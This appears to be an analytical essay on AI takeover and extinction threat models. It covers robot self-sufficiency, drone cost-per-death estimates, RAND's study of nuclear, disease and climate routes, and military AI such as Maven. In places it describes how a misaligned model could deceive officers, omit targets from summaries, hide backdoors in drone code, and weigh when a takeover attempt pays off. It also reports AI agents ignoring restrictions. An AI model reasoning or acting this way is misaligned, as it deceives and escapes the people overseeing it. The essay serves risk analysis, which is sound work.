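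Many of these robots do not do ordinary work. Research and education are an important market for Unitree, one of the two largest makers, according to Counterpoint Research. MERICS reports that the robots in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". In June, the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) described them as slower than people and more expensive than robot arms. This supports Lee's view that companies will often prefer a simple robot with a human helper. Industry executives quoted in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) say the robots struggle when a task departs from the routine. In late November, The Economist still considered humanoids too unreliable, fragile and expensive to replace workers on a large scale, according to the Russian news site Life.ru (2026).

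Reliability matters even more to an AI without people than to a factory owner, because its robots would have to repair each other. If a robot works for *W* days between breakdowns and each repair takes *T* days of robot labour, the share of all robot labour that goes into repairs is

*T* ÷ *W*

Lee gives the example of a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. If a person could repair it in two days, a robot half as efficient would need four. Repairs would then take up four days in every seven, or about 57 per cent of the robots' working time, and they would have to make the spare parts and do everything else in the remaining time. If a repair took a week or more, they would have no time left for other work and their number would shrink.

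Robots can now do some of the jobs on Lee's list. Fortune (2026) reports that a robot repaired power lines in Wuhan in 2022 and that humanoids have taken over inspections at a power facility in Guangzhou. But people are still essential to the industry. According to the same article, the American energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030.

Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing machines much more useful without new hardware. She mentions Google DeepMind's videos of robots coping with small changes in their surroundings. In Butter-Bench, a 2025 test by Andon Labs, language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner through household tasks. The best model completed 40 per cent of them, while people averaged 95 per cent. The test is more than a year old, and newer models might do much better. It also didn't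 involve hands, which Lee considers the harder problem because human fingers have many touch sensors and can control their force precisely.

Robots have helped to build other robots for decades, for example at the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc, but people still supply the parts and maintain the machines. Cotra expects AI to automate AI research first, perhaps within about five years. The resulting systems could then learn mining, electrical engineering and chip-making from much less data than today's systems need, and the main task left would be building enough robots. In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

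Market forecasts fall between them. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts annual shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids by 2030, and the research company Omdia expects shipments to pass a million a year by the early 2030s, according to Fortune. Steady growth from 60,000 shipments in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030 would be a rise of about 70 per cent a year. At that rate, the world would have 100 million humanoids in 2039 if none wore out. Sales of few products grow that fast for so long, and today's robots do wear out. But the forecasts assume that people will keep designing and building the robots, and AI that took over that work could speed it up considerably.

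## Whether drones or other weapons could kill everyone

An AI with enough robots to do without people might still be unable to kill them all. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 scholarly article, points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If 4,000 of the world's eight billion people survived, the share killed would be

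1 − 4,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 99.99995 per cent

Most writing about drones as weapons of mass destruction has much smaller numbers in mind, such as the population of a city.

### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. In the film, a company executive demonstrates tiny drones that find and kill specific people, and says $25 million worth of them could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against politicians and student activists.

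Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, criticised the film a month later in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He agreed that the technology existed but thought the rest of the plot was science fiction. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his list of what the film takes for granted:

- Governments will mass-produce very small killer drones as weapons of mass destruction.
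- Nothing can effectively defend people against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre called these assumptions "questionable, at best" and in some cases "completely fanciful". He pointed out that the US government was already working on ways to jam, hack and shoot down small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also opposed the ban, arguing that terrorists could already turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons and that no treaty would prevent that.

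Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied to Scharre in January 2018. They argued that countries might have good reasons to build large drone forces, that defending against small drones is difficult, and that terrorists could obtain enough of them for a coordinated attack. They found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become "scalable" weapons of mass destruction, meaning an attacker could kill more people just by launching more drones. They also thought the history of arms control contradicted Scharre's pessimism about a ban.

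In his last contribution, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre wrote that people can agree about what is technically feasible and still disagree about how institutions will react to it. He mentioned a recent attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He expected larger attacks with more autonomous drones, and eventually swarms, but doubted that terrorists or other non-state groups would ever have enough drones to cause mass destruction.

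Neither side was arguing about extinction. Two of Scharre's four points concern terrorists and would matter less if a misaligned AI took control of a country's armed forces. The other two would still matter, because somebody would have to build the drones and the drones would have to get past people's defences.

### One drone for every person

Turchin, whose plan for a hidden robot economy depended on conquering the world afterwards, had earlier worked out what it might cost to kill everyone with drones. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), began with a model that he called oversimplified. He took the world's population to be 10 billion, about a third more than it was, and assumed that one drone would kill one person. Cheap camera drones cost $30, so the total was

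10 billion × $30 = $300 billion

Turchin thought that neither terrorists nor superpowers could afford this. He was right about terrorists, but the United States spends roughly three times as much on its armed forces every year. He also suggested that mass production could cut the price of a drone to $10 or less, and that a superpower might spend up to $100 billion on a single weapon, which would buy ten billion drones at $10 each.

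The price matters less than what the model leaves out. In it, every drone works, nobody has any defences, and the drones are already close to their victims. Turchin knew this, and he turned the common objections into a list of conditions. He thought drone swarms could become a global danger only if:

- a basic drone cost less than $10, and perhaps less than $1
- drones could travel more than a thousand kilometres, possibly on larger carriers
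- they could get through defences and outnumbered the people they were attacking
- somebody built enormous numbers of them, and a war, a cyberattack or a mistaken order turned them on civilians
- superintelligence arrived at least several years after small drones could find people by themselves.

He put the chance that drones would cause human extinction at about 1 per cent, without showing how he arrived at the figure. He thought drones were much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation during a world war.

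The last condition looks harder to meet now than in 2018 because general-purpose AI has improved so quickly. This is not reassuring, since Turchin included the condition because a superintelligence might make drone swarms irrelevant by finding a better way to kill people.

### Four hundred dollars a death

Aguirre, one of the four people who had replied to Scharre, returned to the subject two years later. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, wanted to persuade people who worried about AI and extinction that they were neglecting these weapons. He assumed that small killer drones would cost $100 each when mass-produced, that delivering them would double the cost, and that half of them would succeed. Each death would therefore cost

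$100 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $400

and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. At this rate, the $25 million order in *Slaughterbots* would kill 62,500 people, or half of a city of 125,000.

Aguirre compared this with nuclear weapons, which cost billions of dollars to develop and tens to hundreds of millions per warhead. He cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton explosion in the centre of San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people. If that warhead cost $100 million, each death would cost $500, so the drones would be about as cost-effective and much cheaper to develop. He also expected drones to keep getting cheaper and more effective, which has happened much less with nuclear weapons.

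Aguirre defined a weapon of mass destruction as one that a single person can use to kill many people with very little support. Killing more people with rifles takes more gunmen, some of whom may refuse, but drones remove that limit. He also thought governments would be more willing to use drones than nuclear weapons, because drones can target particular groups and leave a city's buildings intact.

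An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point similarly argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction because they can exceed any threshold set for mass casualties. But these arguments are about attacks on the scale of a city, which is a different task from killing everyone.

### Prices and hit rates in a real war

The war in Ukraine has produced much better evidence than was available for either estimate. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* (2025) reports that, according to commanders, drones cause up to 70 to 80 per cent of casualties (dead and wounded), and that some drones cost about $500. President Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more.

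Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, also gives a price of $500 and writes that 75 per cent of some types of drones never reach their targets. If a quarter of these drones each killed one person, and delivery doubled the cost as Aguirre assumed, a death would cost

$500 × 2 ÷ 0.25 = $4,000

The table applies all three sets of assumptions to a city and to the whole world.

| Assumptions | Cost of one death | Cost of 100,000 deaths | Cost of 8 billion deaths |
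|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin: $30 a drone, no failures, free delivery | $30 | $3 million | $240 billion |
| Aguirre: $100 a drone, half succeed, delivery doubles the cost | $400 | $40 million | $3.2 trillion |
| Prices and hit rate from the war: $500 a drone, a quarter succeed, delivery doubles the cost | $4,000 | $400 million | $32 trillion |

Aguirre's assumptions give a global cost close to the world's annual military spending. The wartime figures give about a quarter of the world's annual economic output. Even that is probably too low, since a drone that reaches its target does not always kill someone. But the drones in Ukraine are used against soldiers with jammers and nets. Most civilians have neither, so killing them could take fewer drones.

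Production is a more serious obstacle than money. If only a quarter of drones killed someone, killing eight billion people would take 32 billion drones, and Russia would need more than 21,000 years to make them at the rate Putin announced. But phone makers ship about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, and factories on that scale could make enough drones in about 27 years. A robot economy might do it faster, but other countries would have to overlook or tolerate an extraordinary military build-up.

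### Distance and shelter

All the figures for eight billion deaths also assume that the last person would cost no more to kill than the first. This is the most misleading part of multiplying by the world's population, because an attacker can find many people close together in a city, but those left after the first attacks would be hiding, scattered or far away.

The small drones in Turchin's model could fly only one or two kilometres. One that could fly two kilometres in any direction would cover an area of

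π × 2² ≈ 12.6 square kilometres

and the world has about 135 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica. An attacker would have to release drones in nearly 11 million places to cover it all. Much of that land is empty, but the attacker would not know in advance which parts. Weight would be a smaller problem. Eight billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 800,000 tonnes, which a few of the largest cargo ships could carry to a port. Getting them from the port to every village, farm and mountain hut would be far more difficult. Turchin expected the carriers to cost more than the drones, so Aguirre's assumption that delivery would only double the cost may be too optimistic for an attacker even in a city.

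Turchin was less confident in shelter, because he thought good defences could protect only a small number of people for a limited time. People in basements would need food within days, and people in bunkers would eventually need fresh supplies. But submarines could stay hidden for six months or more, and drones might never reach the most remote islands. He guessed that a few thousand people would have high-quality protection, which is about as many as Vermeer thinks could revive the species.

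Choussat expects jamming to become much less useful as drones become more autonomous, and he thinks nets, interceptors and other defences will struggle to cover a whole city. He fears that a swarm could trap a population indoors for weeks, cutting people off from food and medical care. But he argues that governments might prefer swarms to biological weapons because a swarm can besiege a city "while remaining contained within it". That containment also makes a swarm much less likely to cause extinction, because drones have to be delivered to each place they attack, whereas a contagious disease spreads from person to person.

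The war has partly supported both sides of the *Slaughterbots* debate. Defences stop most drones of some types, as Scharre expected, but the drones that get through still cause most of the casualties. Scharre also correctly forecast larger and more autonomous attacks. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia and attacked dozens of bombers, with AI taking over when drones lost contact with their pilots. A state security service organised that attack, so it does not refute Scharre's doubts about terrorists. His main objection to the film's plot was that governments would not mass-produce very small drones for killing civilians, and no government has been shown to do so.

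### RAND's attempt to describe extinction

Drones are only one of the weapons an AI might use. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They did not try to predict whether an AI would want to do so, and they did not count disasters that left survivors who could rebuild.

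The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively" an extinction threat, because humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis.

Nuclear weapons came closest to supporting the hypothesis. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, and the team concluded that detonating every one would probably leave survivors. The explosions could not hit everyone directly, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would put less ash into the atmosphere than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Aguirre estimates 1 to 7 billion deaths in the first year of a large nuclear war, and even the top of that range would leave about a billion people alive.

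The team considered diseases a plausible extinction threat, although a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. They thought an AI might in principle kill closer to 100 per cent. But some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them.

Changing the climate could also kill everyone, which seems to have surprised the team. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic that people produce in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles.

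An AI would struggle to hide production on this scale. In 2018, atmospheric scientists noticed that emissions of one banned refrigerant had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Three hundred million tonnes is about 23,000 times as much. Unless the AI already controlled them, governments would probably have years to find and close the factories.

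According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep operating without human support, because it would need to go on killing survivors after society had collapsed.

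The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing, but they thought somebody could plausibly build an AI that had all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer thinks extinction would be "immensely challenging" to cause, though it is "not absurd" to say that AI could do it. He opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits. He instead recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better surveillance for pandemics, limits on the dangerous gases and more research on AI safety.

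The word "conclusively" makes the original hypothesis very hard to disprove, because nobody can be certain about a scenario that has never happened. The detailed findings are more informative. They suggest that an AI could not easily kill everyone with existing weapons, but that no obvious physical limit would stop two of the three methods from killing the last survivors.

The first requirement is the most doubtful, because everyone might die as a side effect of something else, as could happen at the end of the Sable story. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but the team looked only at deliberate attacks. An AI building an enormous industrial economy with no regard for people might do similar damage to the climate without aiming to cause extinction.

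### Killing the survivors

RAND's three methods did not include drones, but its finding about isolated communities suggests that drones might be used to kill the survivors of another attack, as they are at the end of *AI 2027*. If a disease left 800,000 people alive and one drone in four killed someone, an AI would need 3.2 million drones to kill the rest. Russia made nearly half that number in a year. The AI would then have to spend most of its effort on finding and reaching the survivors rather than on making enough drones.

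The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, notes that RAND, in its full report, expected the disease scenario to work only if capable robots were common. The Observatory thinks an AI could hire or deceive people instead. That is plausible for the early steps, when helpers might not know what they were doing, but few people would knowingly help to hunt down the last humans.

Turchin thinks a combination of weapons would be more dangerous than any one of them, because each would reach people whom the others missed. Suppose that a nuclear war, a disease and drone attacks would each leave one person in 100 alive. If surviving one had nothing to do with surviving the others, the number left would be

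8 billion × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 8,000

In practice, many of the same people would survive nuclear war, disease and drones. A community on a remote island is far from nuclear targets, can turn away ships during an epidemic and is out of range of most drones. If everyone who escaped the nuclear war and the disease lived in such places, the drones might kill hardly any of them. To kill everyone, an AI would need methods that worked where its other methods had failed.

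### No need to hurry

The Observatory's main criticism of RAND is that an AI would not have to kill everyone in one campaign. It would first need to take control, and people who seize power by force seldom kill all the inhabitants. After German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered. It had about nine million people, so the share killed in the bombing was

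1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013 per cent

The Observatory argues that an AI with that kind of control over humanity could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it liked. It also objects that RAND had no reason to assume a more intelligent AI would use one of the three methods RAND's researchers chose.

The comparison with Rotterdam is useful but incomplete. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country and could carry out its threats, so an AI would need something comparable, such as armed forces that obeyed it. The occupation ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany. People under a global AI takeover could not expect outside rescue, which makes the Observatory's conclusion more worrying than its example suggests.

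A reader of the reply complained that it changed the subject, since RAND had deliberately studied methods of extinction and not loss of control. The complaint is fair, but it also means that RAND's results cannot show that humanity would be safe after losing control, because they mostly concern an AI that has to finish its attack before people can stop it.

With enough time, an AI could end humanity without weapons. If it limited each couple to one child, each generation would be about half the size of the one before. Eight billion people would become about 4,000 after 21 generations, or roughly 600 years. If it prevented all births, humanity would be extinct in little more than a century. To enforce either policy, an AI would need lasting power over everyone, including people in remote places, but it would not need to find them all in the same month.

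### Extinction as a separate claim

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) distinguishes extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment. Each needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could destroy the world's major institutions is not enough to show that it could cause extinction, because scattered survivors might adapt. To show that a collapse of civilisation would be irreversible, one must also explain why nobody could ever rebuild it.

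They also insist that any estimate state the period it covers. Humanity might be very likely to survive the next ten years and still have little chance of surviving the next thousand. Much of the disagreement between RAND and the Observatory comes from considering different periods. RAND's evidence is about whether people would live through an attack, while the Observatory asks what would happen to them under an AI that stayed in power indefinitely.

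Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities of their own, but they do show how the parts fit together. Let *p* be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and *Q* the chance that humanity then avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Let *r* be the chance that one of these happens without such a catastrophe. The total existential risk is

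*p* × (1 − *Q*) + *r*

For illustration, suppose that *p* is 10 per cent, *Q* is 95 per cent and *r* is 2 per cent. The catastrophe then contributes 0.5 percentage points of the 2.5 per cent total, so most of the risk comes from outcomes like gradual disempowerment. If *Q* were 50 per cent, the catastrophe would contribute 5 points, more than *r* does. Shelters, food reserves and defences against drones could raise *Q*, but they would do little to reduce *r*.

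## How armed forces could supply an AI's physical means

An AI would not have to build or buy drones if it could take over the armed forces' existing weapons. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect a superintelligence to invent its own weapons, but Turchin points out that this is only an assumption. A less capable AI, which he calls "young," might not have time to invent anything and would have to use existing military machines.

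Armed forces could supply the means of a takeover in this way only if four things were true:

- States hand decisions about weapons to software.
- That software is a general agent with goals of its own, or such an agent can seize control of it.
- The weapons are numerous enough, and stay supplied for long enough, to affect the outcome.
- People cannot override the software in time.

Most of the new evidence since 2024 is about the first.

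### Drones that choose what to hit

Both sides in Ukraine use drones that fly and attack with less and less human control, according to a New York Times report summarised in Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). Usually a pilot picks the target and AI steers the drone through the last part of its flight. Such a drone counts as semi-autonomous under the American categories.

Ukraine apparently went further around the middle of 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist in June 2026 about a test near Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters flew to the front, switched to a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever targets they found in a set area. They had no link to an operator, so nobody could watch the attack or call it off. According to his account, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian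 soldiers* (2026), pilots then inspected the area with ordinary drones and concluded that the test had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck.

The report of autonomous drones killing people in Ukraine relies on the account of Kokhanovskyy, whose company makes drones, and on what pilots saw afterwards. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) treats the report, which concerns a single test, as unconfirmed. Ukraine bans drones from making the final choice of a human target, although officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was talking with arms companies about loosening the rules. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), drawing on Ars Technica, adds that nobody knows how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots. A United Nations panel had described a possible earlier case in Libya in 2020 but did not establish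 that an autonomous drone had killed anyone.

The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, because investigators could examine the wreckage. Kramer (2026) reported their findings in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* for The New York Times. People had programmed a small winged drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, software on board picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two other people.

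Ukrainian officials first suspected that such drones had no pilots because they had no antennas and carried a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's files were not encrypted. Investigators found the terrain pictures that the drone used to navigate and code showing which kinds of object it was trained to attack.

Much of this evidence comes from one side in the war. But the reporters saw debris from two of the drones, and Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that it had made the computers inside. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

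In both attacks, people decided when and where to send the drones, and software selected what to hit on arrival. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the Russian operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This gave the software real but narrow authority.

### Frontier models at headquarters

The software with the most influence over a war may run in a command centre rather than on a drone. The best-known example is Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US armed forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how image-recognition programs search drone and satellite video and draw boxes around possible targets. A user selects one, and the system ranks the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the attack and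 watches the result on the same screen.

Maven also uses a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Officers can question the model in ordinary language, and it can look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest what to do. Maven used Anthropic's Claude for this. US forces used Maven and Claude when they struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report carried in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). CSIS says this was ten times as many as they could have struck before Maven, and cites reports that US forces also used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

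It is hard to tell how much the frontier model contributed. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS credits image recognition with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase, but outsiders cannot check either figure. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that people have misunderstood AI's role in the Iran strikes and have paid too little attention to how far armed forces are giving up deliberation for speed.

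*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven grew from more than 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026. In June 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced another system, Agent Network. Its AI agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concerns about how much power such agents have and who governs them.

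The Pentagon has also stopped relying on one company. After a dispute with Anthropic, it began moving its classified work to other models, and it has started using frontier models tuned for military work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In August it added Grok and ChatGPT to a general AI portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Much of the portal's use may be for ordinary office work, so the number of models in use is a poor guide to how many help choose targets.

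Chinese researchers are working on planning software too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user, apparently linked to China's Academy of Military Sciences, who built about 16 software modules with Claude. The modules calculated which of an enemy's radars and missile sites to suppress first and which jamming aircraft to send. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic does not report that the Chinese armed forces have adopted the software.

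States have given software much of the work of finding and ranking targets. In a few cases, they have also let it make the final choice of what to hit. No public evidence shows that any state has let a frontier model order attacks without human approval.

### A program on a chip and an agent at headquarters

The Zaporizhzhia drone is a hard case for the second premise because it seems to be what people fear. It killed civilians without a pilot, and nobody could fully predict what it would do because it used machine learning. But it was not an agent with plans. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

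The drone's software compared camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, looked for shapes that resembled its targets and steered towards them. It could not work out that someone might try to stop it, copy itself to another machine or ask another drone for help. A million such drones could kill a great many people, but they would be no more able to plan than one drone. They might go out of control in the engineers' sense, but they would not try to take over a country.

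A frontier model in a command system has no explosives and may not be allowed to fire anything, but it can read reports, make plans, write code and reason about what the people around it will do. If it were misaligned, it could learn which officer approves strikes and what persuades that officer. It could leave a school out of a summary or rank one target above another, and soldiers would carry out the strikes. This makes it a more worrying route to a takeover than the software in a drone, even though a person still has to approve each attack.

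Nobody has shown that a military model has pursued its own goals, but frontier models have ignored restrictions elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) refers to growing research showing that agents built on well-known language models behave unpredictably and dangerously even in harmless settings. It also describes a trend towards smaller models that give users more control, such as WarClaw, an assistant that former soldiers helped train on military tasks. A smaller model would probably be worse at planning a takeover, but it could still make deadly mistakes.

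The two kinds of software are becoming less distinct. Anthropic reports that a group of Russian freelancers used Claude to develop a swarm of attack drones. Each drone would carry a small language model that decided whether to attack, observe or return to base. The model could choose targets, including people, and trigger the explosion without human approval. The drones would share a memory and could keep coordinating if parts of the swarm failed. The group tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic gives no evidence that the system flew in combat. Even in this design, the language model has a narrow mission, and a small model on a drone is much less capable than a frontier model in a data centre.

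A general agent might also gain control of simple drones that have no goals, for example by writing their software. The Russian group had Claude write and test code and save it directly in the project's files. A misaligned model doing the same job for an army could hide a flaw in thousands of drones before they left the factory. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 similarly hides backdoors in military software. CSIS says it is not publicly known whether the US government uses AI agents to write Maven's own code.

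An AI could also take control of military drones by hacking into them. Anthropic describes Russian hackers who used Claude in a spying campaign and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. The case shows that attackers with AI help can reach drone makers, but stealing software is easier than taking command of drones in the field, and humans chose the targets in this campaign.

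### A simple order to a robot army

Turchin argues that the second premise is too strong. Once a large army of robots exists, he writes, no superintelligence is needed to kill everyone, because the instruction is simple enough to write as a three-line program: find a human, kill the human, repeat. A computer virus of limited intelligence, or an order issued by mistake, could then do what people usually expect only of a very advanced AI. He concludes that the distinction between a drone catastrophe and an AI catastrophe largely disappears.

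The program is short because its first line omits most of the work needed to carry it out. Today's drones could not find everyone. An order would also have to reach robots that different companies had built for different governments, and every robot would have to accept it. A standing army that could police the whole world might have solved these problems already. Turchin thinks states might build one to fight terrorists in remote places or to win a world war. He also expects an arms race to produce more weapons than anyone needs, as it did with nuclear weapons. His argument is a good reason not to build such an army, but it does little to show how dangerous today's forces are.

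In the same paper, Turchin restates a broader claim he made with his colleague David Denkenberger, that any AI on its way to global power would become a military AI, even if nobody designed it for war, because it would have to overcome its enemies' resistance. This is plausible for an AI already trying to take over, but it does not explain why an AI would try. An AI that could get what it wanted by trading or persuading might also meet little resistance.

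The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has looked more closely at when trying would make sense. He argues that the usual case for AI risk assumes AIs so powerful that they could take over easily and by many routes. A weaker AI would have to consider how likely it was to fail, how bad failure would be and how well it could do by cooperating. Suppose that it values success at *S*, failure at *F* and its best peaceful alternative at *B*, and that an attempt would succeed with probability *p*. It gains by trying only if

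*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*

which means that *p* must be greater than

(*B* − *F*) ÷ (*S* − *F*)

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to an AI, a failed attack 0 and cooperation 70. The AI should attack only if its chance of success is above 70 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance, it would cooperate. If a robot army that it could hijack raised the chance to 80 per cent, it would do better to attack, even though its goals had not changed.

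The values are invented, and a real AI might not calculate this way. Carlsmith also thinks an AI might have inhibitions, for example against lying or killing, that would rule out some plans. Such inhibitions protect people best when there are few routes to power, because an AI that rules out one route then has few others to choose from. Robot armies would add a route, so they could affect whether an AI attempts a takeover as well as whether it succeeds, unless it is a superintelligence so powerful that it would expect to win without them.

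### Keeping the weapons supplied

The drones used near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia could not have sustained a long campaign on their own. These attack drones usually destroy themselves when they hit something, and soldiers have to bring the next one, charge it and fit the explosive. An AI that seized a warehouse of drones could launch at most one large attack unless people kept working for it. Factories can make drones in great numbers, but this does not help an AI that cannot get them to the front.

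An agent inside command and control would have an easier time. Soldiers would go on loading aircraft and firing missiles as long as they believed the orders came from their own commanders. The AI would then need few autonomous weapons, because it would be using the whole army. But it would have to keep up the deception while commanders met, telephoned each other and saw the results of attacks. An AI might be able to start a battle this way, but to fight for months it would need either commanders who trusted its advice or robots that did the soldiers' work.

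### Time to intervene

Nobody can call back a drone that has no radio link. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that when jamming cuts a drone off behind enemy lines, only the decisions people made before launch still matter, and nobody can check what it saw or attacked, even afterwards. But a hostile AI couldn't reach the drone in flight either, so to misuse it, the AI would have to tamper with its software or orders before launch, when people could still inspect them. A small battery-powered drone will also run out of power, often within an hour.

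Command software stays connected, and people have to approve what it proposes. Whether they have time to do this properly depends partly on the pace. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every

86,400 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds

The pace alone does not show that approval had become a formality. If ten officers shared the work, each would have about 14 minutes per target, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war began.

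The officers' limited information may be a bigger problem. If an AI has read thousands of reports and offers three options, the officer choosing among them has no time to read the reports and may not know what the AI left out. People override a system when they have a reason to suspect it. An officer with separate video of the target might notice a mistake, but an officer who gets all their information through the AI probably would not.

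Removing a model can also be slow. In 2026 President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he could not simply turn on other models, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. In an emergency the Pentagon could presumably cut off a model much faster, but it would then have to fight without the model's help until it had a replacement. A wartime commander might hesitate to do that on suspicion alone.

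### Soldiers who refuse

People in an army can disobey their own leaders as well as approve or reject an AI's suggestions. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal does not always work. In 1989, a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed and the army killed hundreds of people or more.

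In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they start from rulers' dependence on other people, but they worry that the AI systems replacing those people could be loyal to one person. They are most worried about the armed forces, where robots that fully replaced soldiers could obey an individual or a small group. They expect armies to be cautious about such robots but fear that competition will make armies rush. They also warn that someone could build secret loyalties into an AI that others trusted, or that a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

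Software has already reduced the number of people involved in some military work. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the most efficient American targeting team of the Iraq war, according to CSIS. The earlier team had more than 2,000 people and the new one about 20. Suppose that each person had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a criminal order, independently of the others. At least one of 2,000 people would almost certainly object. Among 20 people, the chance would be only

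1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

In practice, people influence each other, and one objection may not stop an attack. The pilots and missile crews could still refuse, but replacing them with robots would remove that protection too.

In a human coup, the AI follows the orders of a person who ends up in power, while in an AI takeover it acts for itself, whatever anyone has told it. Robots that never refuse an order would make both easier. The remedies can conflict, because making AI more obedient reduces the risk of a takeover but can make a coup easier if the wrong person gives the orders. Robots that refused illegal orders would reduce the risk of a coup, although engineers would have to trust the robots' software to recognise such orders.

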